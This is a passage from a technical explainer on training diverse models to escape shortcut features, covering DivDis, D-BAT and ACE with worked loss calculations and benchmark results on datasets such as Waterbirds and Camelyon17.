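- L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL(p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) ⊗ p(ŷⱼ)), the *mutual information* between the predictions of heads i and j on the unlabelled inputs. It is zero if the predictions are independent and grows as one head's answer reveals more about the other's.
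- L_reg(fᵢ) = D_KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)), a regulariser. It compares how often head i predicts each class on the unlabelled inputs with p(y), the class frequencies that the engineer expects. These can be the frequencies in the training labels.

D_KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all outcomes, and it measures how far the distribution p is from q. In the mutual-information term, p is the joint distribution of the two heads' answers, and q is what that distribution would be if the answers were independent.

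Suppose two heads classify the same unlabelled photographs, with these results:

| | Head 2: waterbird | Head 2: landbird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1: waterbird | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Head 1: landbird | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the answers were independent, every cell would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The mutual information is therefore:

2 × 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.25) + 2 × 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

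The next table shows how the result changes with the share of photographs on which the heads agree, assuming each head still predicts each class half of the time.

| Heads agree on | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.693 |
| 80% | 0.193 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.193 |
| 0% | 0.693 |

Lee and colleagues chose the penalty because it is as large for heads that always disagree as for heads that always agree. A head that gives the opposite of another head's answer on every target input still relies on the same feature, so rewarding disagreement alone could produce a useless second rule.

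A head that answers "landbird" for every target input is independent of every other head, so its mutual information penalty is zero. The regulariser discourages this by adding its own penalty, which is 0.693 for such a head if the engineer expects half of the birds to be waterbirds.

Together, the labelled examples and the penalty can lead the heads to learn different rules. Suppose the background matches the bird in half of the target photographs and conflicts with it in the other half. Both heads have to agree on the matching half, which looks like the training data. They can therefore reduce their overall agreement to 50% only by disagreeing on every photograph in the conflicting half. This happens if one head classifies by bird and the other by background.

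The loss does not require that division. It would be just as low if head 1 followed the background in sunny photographs and the bird in cloudy ones, while head 2 did the reverse, as long as the weather was unrelated to both the bird and the background. Such rules are more complicated, and gradient training would probably not find them. The argument also depends on the target photographs being half and half. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later confirmed in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the method works best with this balance.

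Lee and colleagues tracked two heads during training on an artificial task with points on a square. The labelled points filled only two opposite quarters, so a vertical boundary, a horizontal one, or any slanted line between the two classified them equally well. For about the first hundred steps, both heads learned much the same rule that ordinary training produces. Then they diverged until one used the vertical boundary and the other the horizontal one. With 20 heads, the boundaries spread over the whole range of lines that fitted the labels.

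### Choosing a head

After training, every head fits the labelled data, so choosing between them requires other information. Lee and colleagues describe three ways to get it.

In *active querying*, the engineer ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, has a person label the few at the top, and keeps the head that gets the most right. With two classes and two heads, one head is right and the other wrong on each of these inputs. If one head classifies by bird and the other by background, labelling a single photograph of a duck in a forest can be enough to choose between them.

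In *random querying*, a person labels randomly chosen target inputs. They can do this before training, because the choice of inputs does not depend on the heads, but they will waste some labels on inputs where the heads agree.

The engineer can also choose a head without target labels by inspecting the heads on the training images. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction. In Shah and colleagues' images, which join a digit to a vehicle, one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, although both gave the same answer. A person who knew that only the vehicle mattered could have chosen the right head from one image. This works only if people know which region should matter and the competing features lie in different places. A drain and a collapsed lung, for example, may overlap.

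Lee and colleagues used active querying with 16 labels in most experiments and found that this was enough to pick the better of two heads. On the digit and vehicle images, one actively chosen label was enough, compared with about 32 random ones. They also proved how many random labels are sufficient to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

Here Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best and second-best heads. With two heads, a gap of 0.4 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 55 labels. With 20 heads it gives 84, so the number of labels grows slowly as heads are added. A gap of 0.1 between two heads raises the number to 877, but choosing the wrong head then does less harm.

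### Results when the shortcut is perfect

The main measure in these experiments is *worst-group accuracy*. Researchers divide the test data into groups by label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, and report the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Average accuracy can be high even when a model relies on a shortcut, if the groups where the shortcut fails are small.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds onto new backgrounds. In their training set, 95% of birds have the matching background, and only 56 of 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Lee and colleagues removed the mismatched images, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They made similar changes to CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and to MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether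 one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a shortcut because they often appear in contradictions.

The table gives worst-group accuracy with two heads. *Group DRO* minimises the error on the worst group in the training data.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
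| CelebA | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best in five of the six cases. In the sixth, wavy hair, ordinary training did better, perhaps because the cheekbones were harder to learn than the hair. The regulariser helped in four cases, by four to six percentage points, and made almost no difference in the other two.

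The comparison shows that DivDis can solve a problem that the other methods cannot, but not that it makes better use of the same data. Group DRO cannot help without mismatched examples, and neither it nor ordinary training used the unlabelled inputs. Lee and colleagues expected both to fail. They also used the Waterbirds validation set as their unlabelled data, where Sagawa and colleagues had placed each type of bird equally often on land and water, the ideal mixture for the mutual-information penalty.

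The comparison is fairer when every method gets some labels from the target data. On Waterbirds and one of the CelebA tasks, DivDis with four labels had a higher worst-group accuracy than two alternatives with 128. One alternative added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain only the last layer of an already trained network. DivDis still had the advantage of the unlabelled inputs, but these are often much cheaper to collect than labels.

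Another experiment tested whether the gain came from training the heads to differ or from choosing between them. Two separately trained networks, combined as an ensemble, reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8% on the modified Waterbirds. Choosing the better of the two with target labels raised this only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. Selection hardly helps when both networks have learned the same shortcut. (The ensemble did much better than the single network in the table above, so the two comparisons may have used different training settings.)

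On the digit and vehicle images, DivDis classified more than 75% of target images by their vehicles, while ordinary training and two other methods did no better than guessing. The difference disappeared as Lee and colleagues mixed in more training images whose digit and vehicle did not match, because the right rule could then be learned from the labels.

They also tried a task with four features that each predicted the label perfectly. Each input was a collage of a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph of an object. For each feature, they reported the accuracy of whichever head used it best:

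| Feature | 2 heads | 4 heads | Best possible on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 66.5% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 62.5% | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| Object | 51.5% | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing gives 50%. Four heads did better than two, but none learned much about the objects. A method by Damien Teney and colleagues, which trains separate networks to respond to different parts of the input, reached 58.4% on objects with 16 networks. If the correct rule had been based on objects, DivDis would have had no good head to choose.

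### Results when the shortcut is only common

In most real data a shortcut sometimes fails, and a training method can learn from the exceptions. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train a network briefly, find the examples it gets wrong, and train a second network with more weight on those examples. On Waterbirds, many of these mistakes are birds on the wrong background. The method, known as JTT, needs no background labels during training, but it needs them for a small validation set used to choose the training settings.

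Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with JTT and two other methods on the original Waterbirds data and on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. They chose the settings either by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, or by average accuracy, which does not. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Settings chosen by | CVaR DRO | Learning from Failure | JTT | DivDis |
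|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 75.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | Average accuracy | 62.0% | 44.1% | 62.5% | 81.0% |
| CelebA | Worst-group accuracy | 64.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 55.0% |
| CelebA | Average accuracy | 36.1% | 24.4% | 40.6% | 55.0% |

If group labels are available, JTT is slightly better than DivDis on Waterbirds and far better on CelebA. Without group labels, DivDis is best on both, though 55% on CelebA is a poor result. DivDis's main advantage here is that engineers can tune it with less information.

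DivDis users still have to choose λ₁ and λ₂ carefully. Lee and colleagues tried 25 combinations on Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 85.6%. The combination with the highest accuracy on held-out data like the training data had a worst-group accuracy of 84.7%, so ordinary labelled data were enough to find a good one. Sagawa and colleagues had reached 86.0% with group DRO, but they needed to know the background of every training photograph.

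Two tests on medical data involved shortcuts that researchers had not planted. On the chest X-rays, Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier gives a random patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a random patient without one. For patients without a drain, this figure rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it barely changed, from 0.904 to 0.902. The gain was small, but it came among the patients for whom a classifier can't use the drain as a shortcut. The researchers had chosen the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed drains, which they could do only because they already knew about the shortcut.

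The other test, Camelyon17, requires a model to detect tumours in lymph node images from a hospital that supplied none of its training labels. DivDis classified 90.4% of these images correctly, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images. These are average accuracies, and nobody had identified a particular shortcut in the data, so the result shows that DivDis can help when the hospital changes, but not that its heads found a shortcut like the drain and an alternative to it.

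### Independent predictions and independent failures

Lee and colleagues say that ensembles work best when their members make errors independently, and that DivDis exploits this by maximising disagreement. However, models' predictions can be independent even when their errors are not.

Suppose two classes are equally common, two heads are each right on 90% of inputs, and their failures are independent within each class. The heads agree on 82% of inputs, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. The mutual information between their predictions is 0.22 nats, so the penalty would push them apart although their failures are already independent.

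If the penalty is zero and each head predicts each class half of the time, the heads disagree on half of the inputs. With two classes, one head is wrong on each of those inputs, so their error rates must add up to at least 50%. At most one head can have an error rate below 25%. If the error rates are a and b, the probability that both fail is:

P(both fail) = a × b − (½ − a) × (½ − b)

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula, with a covariance of −(½ − a)(½ − b), which is negative whenever both heads are better than guessing.

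| Error rate of head 1 | Error rate of head 2 | Both fail | Both fail, if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 45% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0% | 6.25% |

The heads in the last row never fail together, but each is wrong on a quarter of all inputs. A reactor that shut down whenever either head signalled danger would shut down in every dangerous state. If the errors were spread evenly over both classes, it would also shut down in half of all safe states.

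*DICE* (Rame and Cord, 2021), a method for training ensembles, avoids this conflict by removing only the information that members share beyond what the correct class explains. Two accurate members can then agree on the answer as long as they reach it from different features. The method requires the correct class of every example, which unlabelled inputs don't have.

A majority vote of DivDis heads could be worse than one of them. Suppose one of three heads has learned the correct rule, the other two are independent of it and of each other, and the classes are again equally common. Each of the other two is then wrong on half of the inputs, and together they outvote the correct head on the 25% of inputs where both are wrong. DivDis therefore keeps only the head that does best on the labelled target inputs, which leaves no redundancy.

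## D-BAT: training each new model to disagree with the earlier ones

*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training. D-BAT trains complete models one after another and pushes each new model towards the opposite of its predecessors' answers, whereas DivDis, from the same year, trains all its heads at once and pushes their predictions towards independence. Both methods use labelled training examples and unlabelled target inputs.

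The first model trains in the ordinary way, and its weights then stay fixed. The second starts from new random weights and is trained to match the labels on the training data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first model on the target inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models together, but found that this was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complicated rules and miss the simplest one, which may be the right one.

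### The penalty for agreeing

With two classes, 0 and 1, training the second model minimises this sum:

error on the labelled examples + α × agreement penalty on the target inputs

The engineer chooses the weight α, and α = 0 gives ordinary separate training. The penalty for one target input is:

−ln(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

Here p₁(0) is the probability that model 1 gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the two models would answer differently if each picked a class at random according to its own probabilities. Suppose model 1 gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for some photograph:

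| Model 2's probability for "waterbird" | Chance of different answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

If model 1 is completely certain, the penalty equals the ordinary training error for an example labelled with the opposite of model 1's answer. If model 1 gives both classes a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever model 2 predicts, so the input has no effect on model 2's training.

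For tasks with many classes, Pagliardini and colleagues keep the class that one of the models predicts, merge all the others into a second class, and apply the same formula. When there are several earlier models, they average the penalty over them.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that the penalty in this extension can be small even when both models predict the same class. Suppose a task has 65 classes and model 1 is certain that a picture shows a mug. If model 2 gives "mug" a probability of 0.1 and spreads the rest evenly, each other class gets 0.014. The penalty is only 0.11, but model 2's first choice is still "mug". In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, a replacement loss produced significantly more disagreement, though D-BAT's came fairly close on average. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) add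 in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that nobody has proved that minimising D-BAT's loss also maximises the actual disagreement between the models. They proved that two related losses can fail to do this, but did not analyse D-BAT's.

### Opposite predictions instead of independent ones

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when two models disagree on every target input, whereas mutual information is then as high as when they always agree. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that this makes mutual information the wrong measure, and they illustrate the problem with Lee and colleagues' task of classifying points on a square. The first model had a horizontal boundary, and the target inputs came only from the two quarters of the square without labelled points, where a model with a vertical boundary always gives the opposite answer. D-BAT's penalty is therefore lowest for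 the vertical boundary, while mutual information is lowest for a diagonal one that disagrees with the first model on half of the points.

The result depends on their choice of target inputs. If the inputs cover the whole square, the horizontal and vertical boundaries disagree on only half of them, and mutual information favours the vertical boundary. Benoit and colleagues later confirmed that each method works best with its own mixture of target inputs.

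D-BAT can compute its penalty on one input at a time, so small batches are enough, whereas estimating mutual information requires predictions on many inputs.

### The argument from discrepancy

Pagliardini and colleagues derive the method from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained under one set of conditions and used under another. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced *discrepancy*, a distance between two sets of conditions that roughly measures how much more two models can disagree under one set than under the other. A later refinement, *generalised discrepancy*, is less conservative because it considers only some of the possible models.

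D-BAT's version considers only rules that fit the training labels. Model 1's error rate on the target inputs is the rate at which it disagrees with the correct rule. Nobody knows that rule, but suppose that a single rule is correct in both the training and the target conditions. It must then be one of the rules that fit the training labels, so:

target error of model 1 ≤ largest disagreement on target inputs between model 1 and any rule that fits the training labels

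If no such rule disagrees with model 1 on more than 40% of the target inputs, model 1 is wrong on at most 40% of them. Training model 2 is a search for the rule that disagrees most with model 1. A good search gives an estimate of model 1's worst-case error rate. It also makes the models differ, so one of them may be close to the correct rule.

The argument fails if the correct answers follow different rules in the two conditions. The argument also requires a search that finds the largest possible disagreement, since a search that stops at 25% when 40% is possible gives a limit that is too low. The limit is useful only if the models are not too flexible. A network that can fit any labels could match every training example and contradict model 1 on every target input, which would give a limit of 100%.

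Rosenfeld and Garg avoided this last problem by restricting the second model to linear functions of the features that the first network had already learned. Apart from networks whose training had deliberately made the two conditions look alike, their upper limit on the error held in every test, but it was too high by 28 percentage points on average. A tighter version held in 98.9% of cases, with an average gap of 15 points. Their method uses a different loss from D-BAT's, so these results are evidence for the general argument but not for D-BAT itself.

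### A theorem about two features

Pagliardini and colleagues also proved that, in a very simple case, D-BAT makes the second model use a different feature. The reactor example has the same structure. Model 1 has learned the pump rule, and the target inputs are the two combinations that the records lack:

| Coolant too hot | Pump on | Where it occurs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training data | Dangerous | Dangerous |
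| No | No | Training data | Safe | Safe |
| Yes | No | Target inputs | Safe | Dangerous |
| No | Yes | Target inputs | Dangerous | Safe |

The labels determine model 2's answers in the first two rows, and the penalty is lowest when model 2 contradicts model 1 in the last two. All four of model 2's answers then match the temperature rule.

The theorem assumes that there are only two features, that each predicts the label perfectly in the training data, that model 1 uses only one of them, and that model 2 reaches the lowest possible loss. The proof also needs target inputs in which the features conflict. With a third feature, the result can fail. If a vibration alarm also matched the label in every training record, there would be six unseen combinations of feature values, and a model that contradicted the pump rule on all six would match neither the temperature rule nor the vibration rule.

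### Choosing the weight

If some target inputs look like the training data, the labels and the penalty conflict. Suppose all four combinations in the table are equally common among the target inputs and model 1 is certain of its answers. When the coolant is hot and the pump is on, the labels favour "dangerous" and the penalty favours "safe". The total loss is lowest when model 2 gives "dangerous" a probability of 2/(2 + α), which is 95% at α = 0.1, 67% at α = 1 and 33% at α = 4. A large weight therefore makes model 2 wrong about states that the records cover well.

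Pagliardini and colleagues used weights between 1 and 0.000001, and smaller ones when the target inputs resembled the training data. They found that large networks needed smaller weights because such networks can disagree without learning any new feature. If a network can tell target inputs from training examples, it can follow model 1's rule on the training examples and reverse it on the target inputs. The researchers list this as D-BAT's main limitation, since a poor choice of target inputs can create a new shortcut.

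The loss needs no target labels, but the researchers used labelled validation data to choose the weight and the better model. These data came from conditions like those of the test in every image task except the tumour task, Camelyon17, where they came from a different hospital.

### Models that never fail together

Suppose model 1 is wrong on 30% of the target inputs in a two-class task, and model 2 always gives the opposite answer. Exactly one of them is right on each input, so model 2 is wrong on 70% and they never fail together. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 21% of inputs (0.3 × 0.7). The covariance of their failures is therefore 0 − 0.21 = −0.21, the lowest these error rates allow.

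Voting cannot improve the answers, because the two models tie on every input. Breaking each tie with a coin toss gives an error rate of 50%, which is worse than model 1 alone. If a reactor shut down whenever either model signalled danger, it would shut down in every state, safe or not. Picking the right model for each input would remove all errors, but with two classes, that requires already knowing the answer.

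The engineer can instead choose one model for all inputs. In this example model 1 is the better choice, so training model 2 has not helped. If model 1 had learned a shortcut and was wrong on 70% of the inputs, switching to model 2 would reduce the error rate to 30%. The engineer can't tell these cases apart without labels, because the models disagree on every input in both. With eleven randomly chosen labelled inputs, the better model would be right on more of them than the other about 92% of the time.

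With two classes, if the first two models disagree, a third must agree with one of them. If models 1 and 2 are certain and always opposed, D-BAT's average penalty on the third is lowest when it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The penalty therefore pushes the third model toward uncertainty rather than a new rule. A majority vote of the three doesn't help either, because the first two cancel out and the result is always model 3's answer. With three or more classes, all three models can give different answers, but then at least two are wrong and there is no majority.

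### Results when the shortcut is perfect

Pagliardini and colleagues built three datasets in which a simple feature and a more complex one both predicted the label perfectly in the training images, but only the complex one still did in the test images. They trained two models and reported the accuracy of whichever did better on the validation data. That was the second model, because the first, trained in the ordinary way, did little better than guessing.

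| Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | D-BAT, target inputs like the test images | D-BAT, target inputs of other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a coloured digit | Colour | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Coat or dress, joined to a digit | Digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Car or truck, joined to a digit | Digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

For the last column, the target inputs showed objects that never appeared in the test. In the vehicle task, for example, they showed digits joined to animals and other objects, but no cars or trucks. The second model still improved, though the gain on vehicles fell from 23 points to 8. The coloured-digit test in that column used only five digits, so guessing would give 20%, and ordinary training reached 27.1%.

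These results show that D-BAT can find the second of two known features. Methods such as Just Train Twice can't find it here, because the first model makes no training mistakes for them to learn from. D-BAT also did better than Damien Teney's method on a similar task, but Pagliardini and colleagues gave Teney's method only two output heads, while his own experiments used up to 96.

### Results on natural and medical images

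The researchers also used the original Waterbirds data, Camelyon17, and Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of household and office objects. On Office-Home, the models trained on product photographs and clip art and were tested on ordinary photographs. The table compares D-BAT with ordinary training, for a single model and for an ensemble of two. The single D-BAT model is again whichever of the two had the higher validation accuracy.

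| Test images | Target inputs | Single model, ordinary | Single model, D-BAT | Ensemble, ordinary | Ensemble, D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Like the test images | 86.0% | 88.7% | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home | Like the test images | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| Office-Home | Artistic images | 51.7% | 51.7% | 53.9% | 54.5% |
| Camelyon17 | From the test hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
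| Camelyon17 | From another hospital | 80.3% | 88.8% | 80.9% | 85.9% |

On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, the chosen D-BAT model beat the D-BAT ensemble by up to three points, because averaging brings back the weaker model's mistakes. On Office-Home the ensemble was better, but ordinary ensembles gained almost as much over single models. D-BAT's advantage over ordinary ensembles was 0.6 or 0.7 points, which is close to the variation between runs. The many-class penalty may partly explain why the advantage was so small, since Office-Home has 65 classes.

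The largest gain, about 13 points on Camelyon17, came with the smallest weight on the disagreement penalty, one millionth. At that weight, the gradient at the model's output from a target input is at most a millionth as large as that from a badly misclassified training example. The penalty may matter late in training, when the model already fits the labels, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from disagreement. The Waterbirds figures are accuracies over all test images, so they cannot be compared with the worst-group results for DivDis.

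### Unfamiliar inputs

Disagreement can still be a useful warning. If one model gives a class a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.05, their average is 0.5, and an operator can see that the ensemble gives no clear answer. Ordinary ensembles often lack this signal because their members make the same mistakes with high confidence.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with models that had learned to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. The target inputs were the digits 2 to 9 and random crops. The researchers then blended a 0 and a 1 in varying proportions, including proportions below 0% and above 100%, which produce images unlike any digit. Both ordinary and D-BAT ensembles classified about 99% of normal test digits correctly. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain far from it. The uncertainty varied a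 good deal from run to run, which they attribute to the many ways two models can disagree.

In a second test, ensembles of four models learned five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. D-BAT used the other five classes as target inputs. The researchers then showed the ensembles pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, so every confident answer was a mistake. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, as did single networks that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off some of their units (MC-Dropout). Most of the D-BAT ensembles' probabilities were below 0.7. On the five familiar classes, D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for ordinary ensembles and 90.4% for MC-Dropout. However, the CIFAR-100 pictures were much like the target inputs, which may have made them easier to recognise as unfamiliar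 than less similar pictures would be.

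## What training for disagreement achieves, and what it depends on

DivDis and D-BAT need unlabelled target inputs, and an engineer has to collect these without knowing which rule is correct. Benoit and colleagues varied the target inputs, the starting network and the number of models. Changing the inputs or the network could shift accuracy by tens of percentage points, while adding models hardly helped.

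### How often the shortcut still works

The *spurious ratio* is the share of target inputs on which the shortcut still gives the correct answer. If a third of the target photographs show waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the ratio is two thirds.

Suppose model 1 follows the shortcut. A second model that fits the training labels can differ from model 1 only on the conflicting inputs, where the correct rule always gives a different answer from the shortcut.

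With two equally common classes, DivDis's penalty is lowest when the models disagree on half of the target inputs. If the ratio is r, and r is at most 0.5, the second model therefore contradicts the shortcut on 0.5/(1 − r) of the conflicting inputs:

| Spurious ratio | Correct rule contradicts the shortcut on | DivDis's second model contradicts it on | Share of conflicting inputs the second model gets right |
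|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

D-BAT pushes its second model to disagree with the first on every input, which matches the correct rule only at a ratio of 0. At a ratio of 0.5, a large enough weight on the penalty makes the second model give the opposite answer to the first on every input, even the training examples.

Benoit and colleagues proved both results for points on a square, the task Lee and colleagues had used. They trained DivDis's models one after another, as D-BAT does, so that only the penalties differed. As the ratio rose from 0 to 0.5, DivDis's second boundary turned from a diagonal to the correct vertical line, while D-BAT's turned away from it.

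On the images that join a digit to a vehicle, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points as the ratio moved away from each method's best value. Changing the penalty's weight or adding models did not make up the loss. The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where the models had to recognise hair colour and gender was the shortcut:

| Spurious ratio | D-BAT | DivDis, trained one model at a time |
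|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the expected ratio, but its accuracy there was less than two points higher than at its next best ratio. DivDis matched D-BAT even at the ratio where D-BAT did best. These are average accuracies, which can hide larger changes in the worst group.

### The network that training starts from

Training models to disagree is not enough to find the correct rule. Suppose four target inputs are all safe. There are six ways to label exactly two of them dangerous, and a seventh rule labels all four dangerous. Any two of these seven rules agree on at most two inputs, so the set is very diverse, but no rule is right on more than two. Benoit and colleagues use a construction from coding theory to prove that there can be 2N − 1 such rules for N target inputs, for example when N is a power of two.

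A flexible network can fit any of these rules, so something other than the penalty has to steer it to a sensible one. Benoit and colleagues looked at which rules networks learn easily. They trained two networks with different starting weights on the same rule's labels, then measured how often the two agreed on new images. Agreement was 63% for random labels and 83% for the correct rule. It was 82% and 81% for the rules that D-BAT and DivDis found, so networks could learn those rules consistently, but the rules classified only 60% and 57% of the test images correctly.

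A network's design and *pretraining* affect which rules it learns easily. Pretraining is earlier training on other images that sets the network's starting weights. The next table gives accuracy on two tasks for some of the networks that Benoit and colleagues tried. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracy on the version with a perfect shortcut. Each cell lists the results of ordinary training, D-BAT and DivDis, in that order. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a different design from ResNet-50, and MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining without labels.

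| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6%, 15.0%, 25.0% | 10.4%, 9.5%, 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, labelled ImageNet | 30.1%, 67.7%, 70.5% | 58.3%, 58.2%, 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, labelled ImageNet | 33.1%, 57.2%, 22.7% | 75.9%, 79.2%, 70.7% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9%, 55.5%, 38.9% | 61.2%, 61.9%, 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2%, 47.6%, 11.2% | 55.5%, 61.6%, 10.3% |

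On Waterbirds, which has a planted shortcut, D-BAT and DivDis raised the score of a ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled images by about 40 points. On Office-Home, D-BAT added at most about six points in these rows, and DivDis always did worse than ordinary training. Choosing a better starting network helped far more there.

No network was best on both tasks, and accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to performance on them. The MAE network was the best on ImageNet after further training but was well behind the leaders on these tasks. DivDis's 70.5% on Waterbirds is lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues switched off the random alterations that Lee and colleagues make to training images, and they used a different copy of the dataset.

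They then trained up to five models from the second-best starting network to see whether more models would close the gap. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's second model reached 57.1%, and the third, fourth and fifth each reached about 45%, so the extra models did not improve the best result. DivDis's best head stayed between 48% and 52%. With up to 64 heads, DivDis did even worse, perhaps because its penalty averages over all pairs of heads and becomes hard to minimise. Lee and colleagues had found that four heads beat two on their collages, but those images contained four planted features.

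The best network can also depend on the target inputs. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two sets of five and built two artificial shortcuts, each of which perfectly predicted the set in the training data. An MLP, a simple network, tends to learn one of them, and a ResNet-18 tends to learn the other.

| Target inputs | D-BAT with the MLP | D-BAT with the ResNet-18 |
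|---|---|---|
| MLP's shortcut always wrong, ResNet's right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's shortcut always wrong, MLP's right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked for whichever network had learned the shortcut that always failed. The researchers designed the data to produce this reversal, so the result shows that the best choice can change, but not how often it does in practice.

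### ACE: disagreeing on only some of the target inputs

Engineers cannot determine the spurious ratio from unlabelled inputs. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs only a lower limit on the *mix rate*, the share of target inputs on which two rules disagree. With one shortcut and one correct rule, the mix rate is 1 minus the spurious ratio.

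ACE trains two heads together on the labelled examples. In each batch of target inputs, it also picks out those on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, and trains the heads to disagree there with more confidence. Suppose that a batch has ten inputs and the engineer sets the lower limit at 20%. ACE then picks one input for each of the two ways of disagreeing. If head 1 gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.7 for some input and head 2 gives it 0.4, the chance of the pattern "dangerous, safe" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If no other input in the batch has a higher chance of that pattern, ACE treats the pattern as the correct labels for the two heads and adds the usual error:

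−ln(0.7) − ln(0.6) = 0.87

As the heads move towards 0.99 for their assigned answers, this error falls to 0.02. The other inputs add nothing to the loss, so the heads can agree on them. The lower limit starts at zero and rises during training.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules reaches the lowest possible loss whenever the limit for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true rate. With D-BAT, the correct pair reaches the lowest loss only when the two rules always disagree, and with DivDis only when their answers are independent. They also point out that independent rules don't always disagree on half of the inputs. If each of two rules calls 10% of inputs dangerous, independent answers differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The proof is of limited use, however, because ordinary training without any penalty also gives the correct pair the lowest loss. A good loss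 must also be higher for the wrong pairs.

The researchers tested ACE on six tasks with perfect shortcuts, including the square, the joined images, Waterbirds, faces and sentence pairs. They set the mix rate at five values from 10% to 100% and measured how well the heads learned both the correct rule and the shortcut. With the lower limit on the mix rate set to 10%, ACE beat the other methods at a mix rate of 10%. With the limit set to 50%, it beat them at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. If the true rate is 10%, a 50% limit forces one of the heads to be wrong on at least 40% of the inputs. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as the theory predicts. D-BAT's median gain was low at every rate. The researchers attribute this to tasks where neither rule is clearly simpler, so D-BAT's first model learns a mixture of the two.

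ACE therefore relaxes an exact assumption, but the engineer still has to guess the limit. The researchers suggest trying several limits and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably raise the loss on held-out inputs. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on photographs. They acknowledge that they knew the true rate when they chose the threshold for a noticeable rise.

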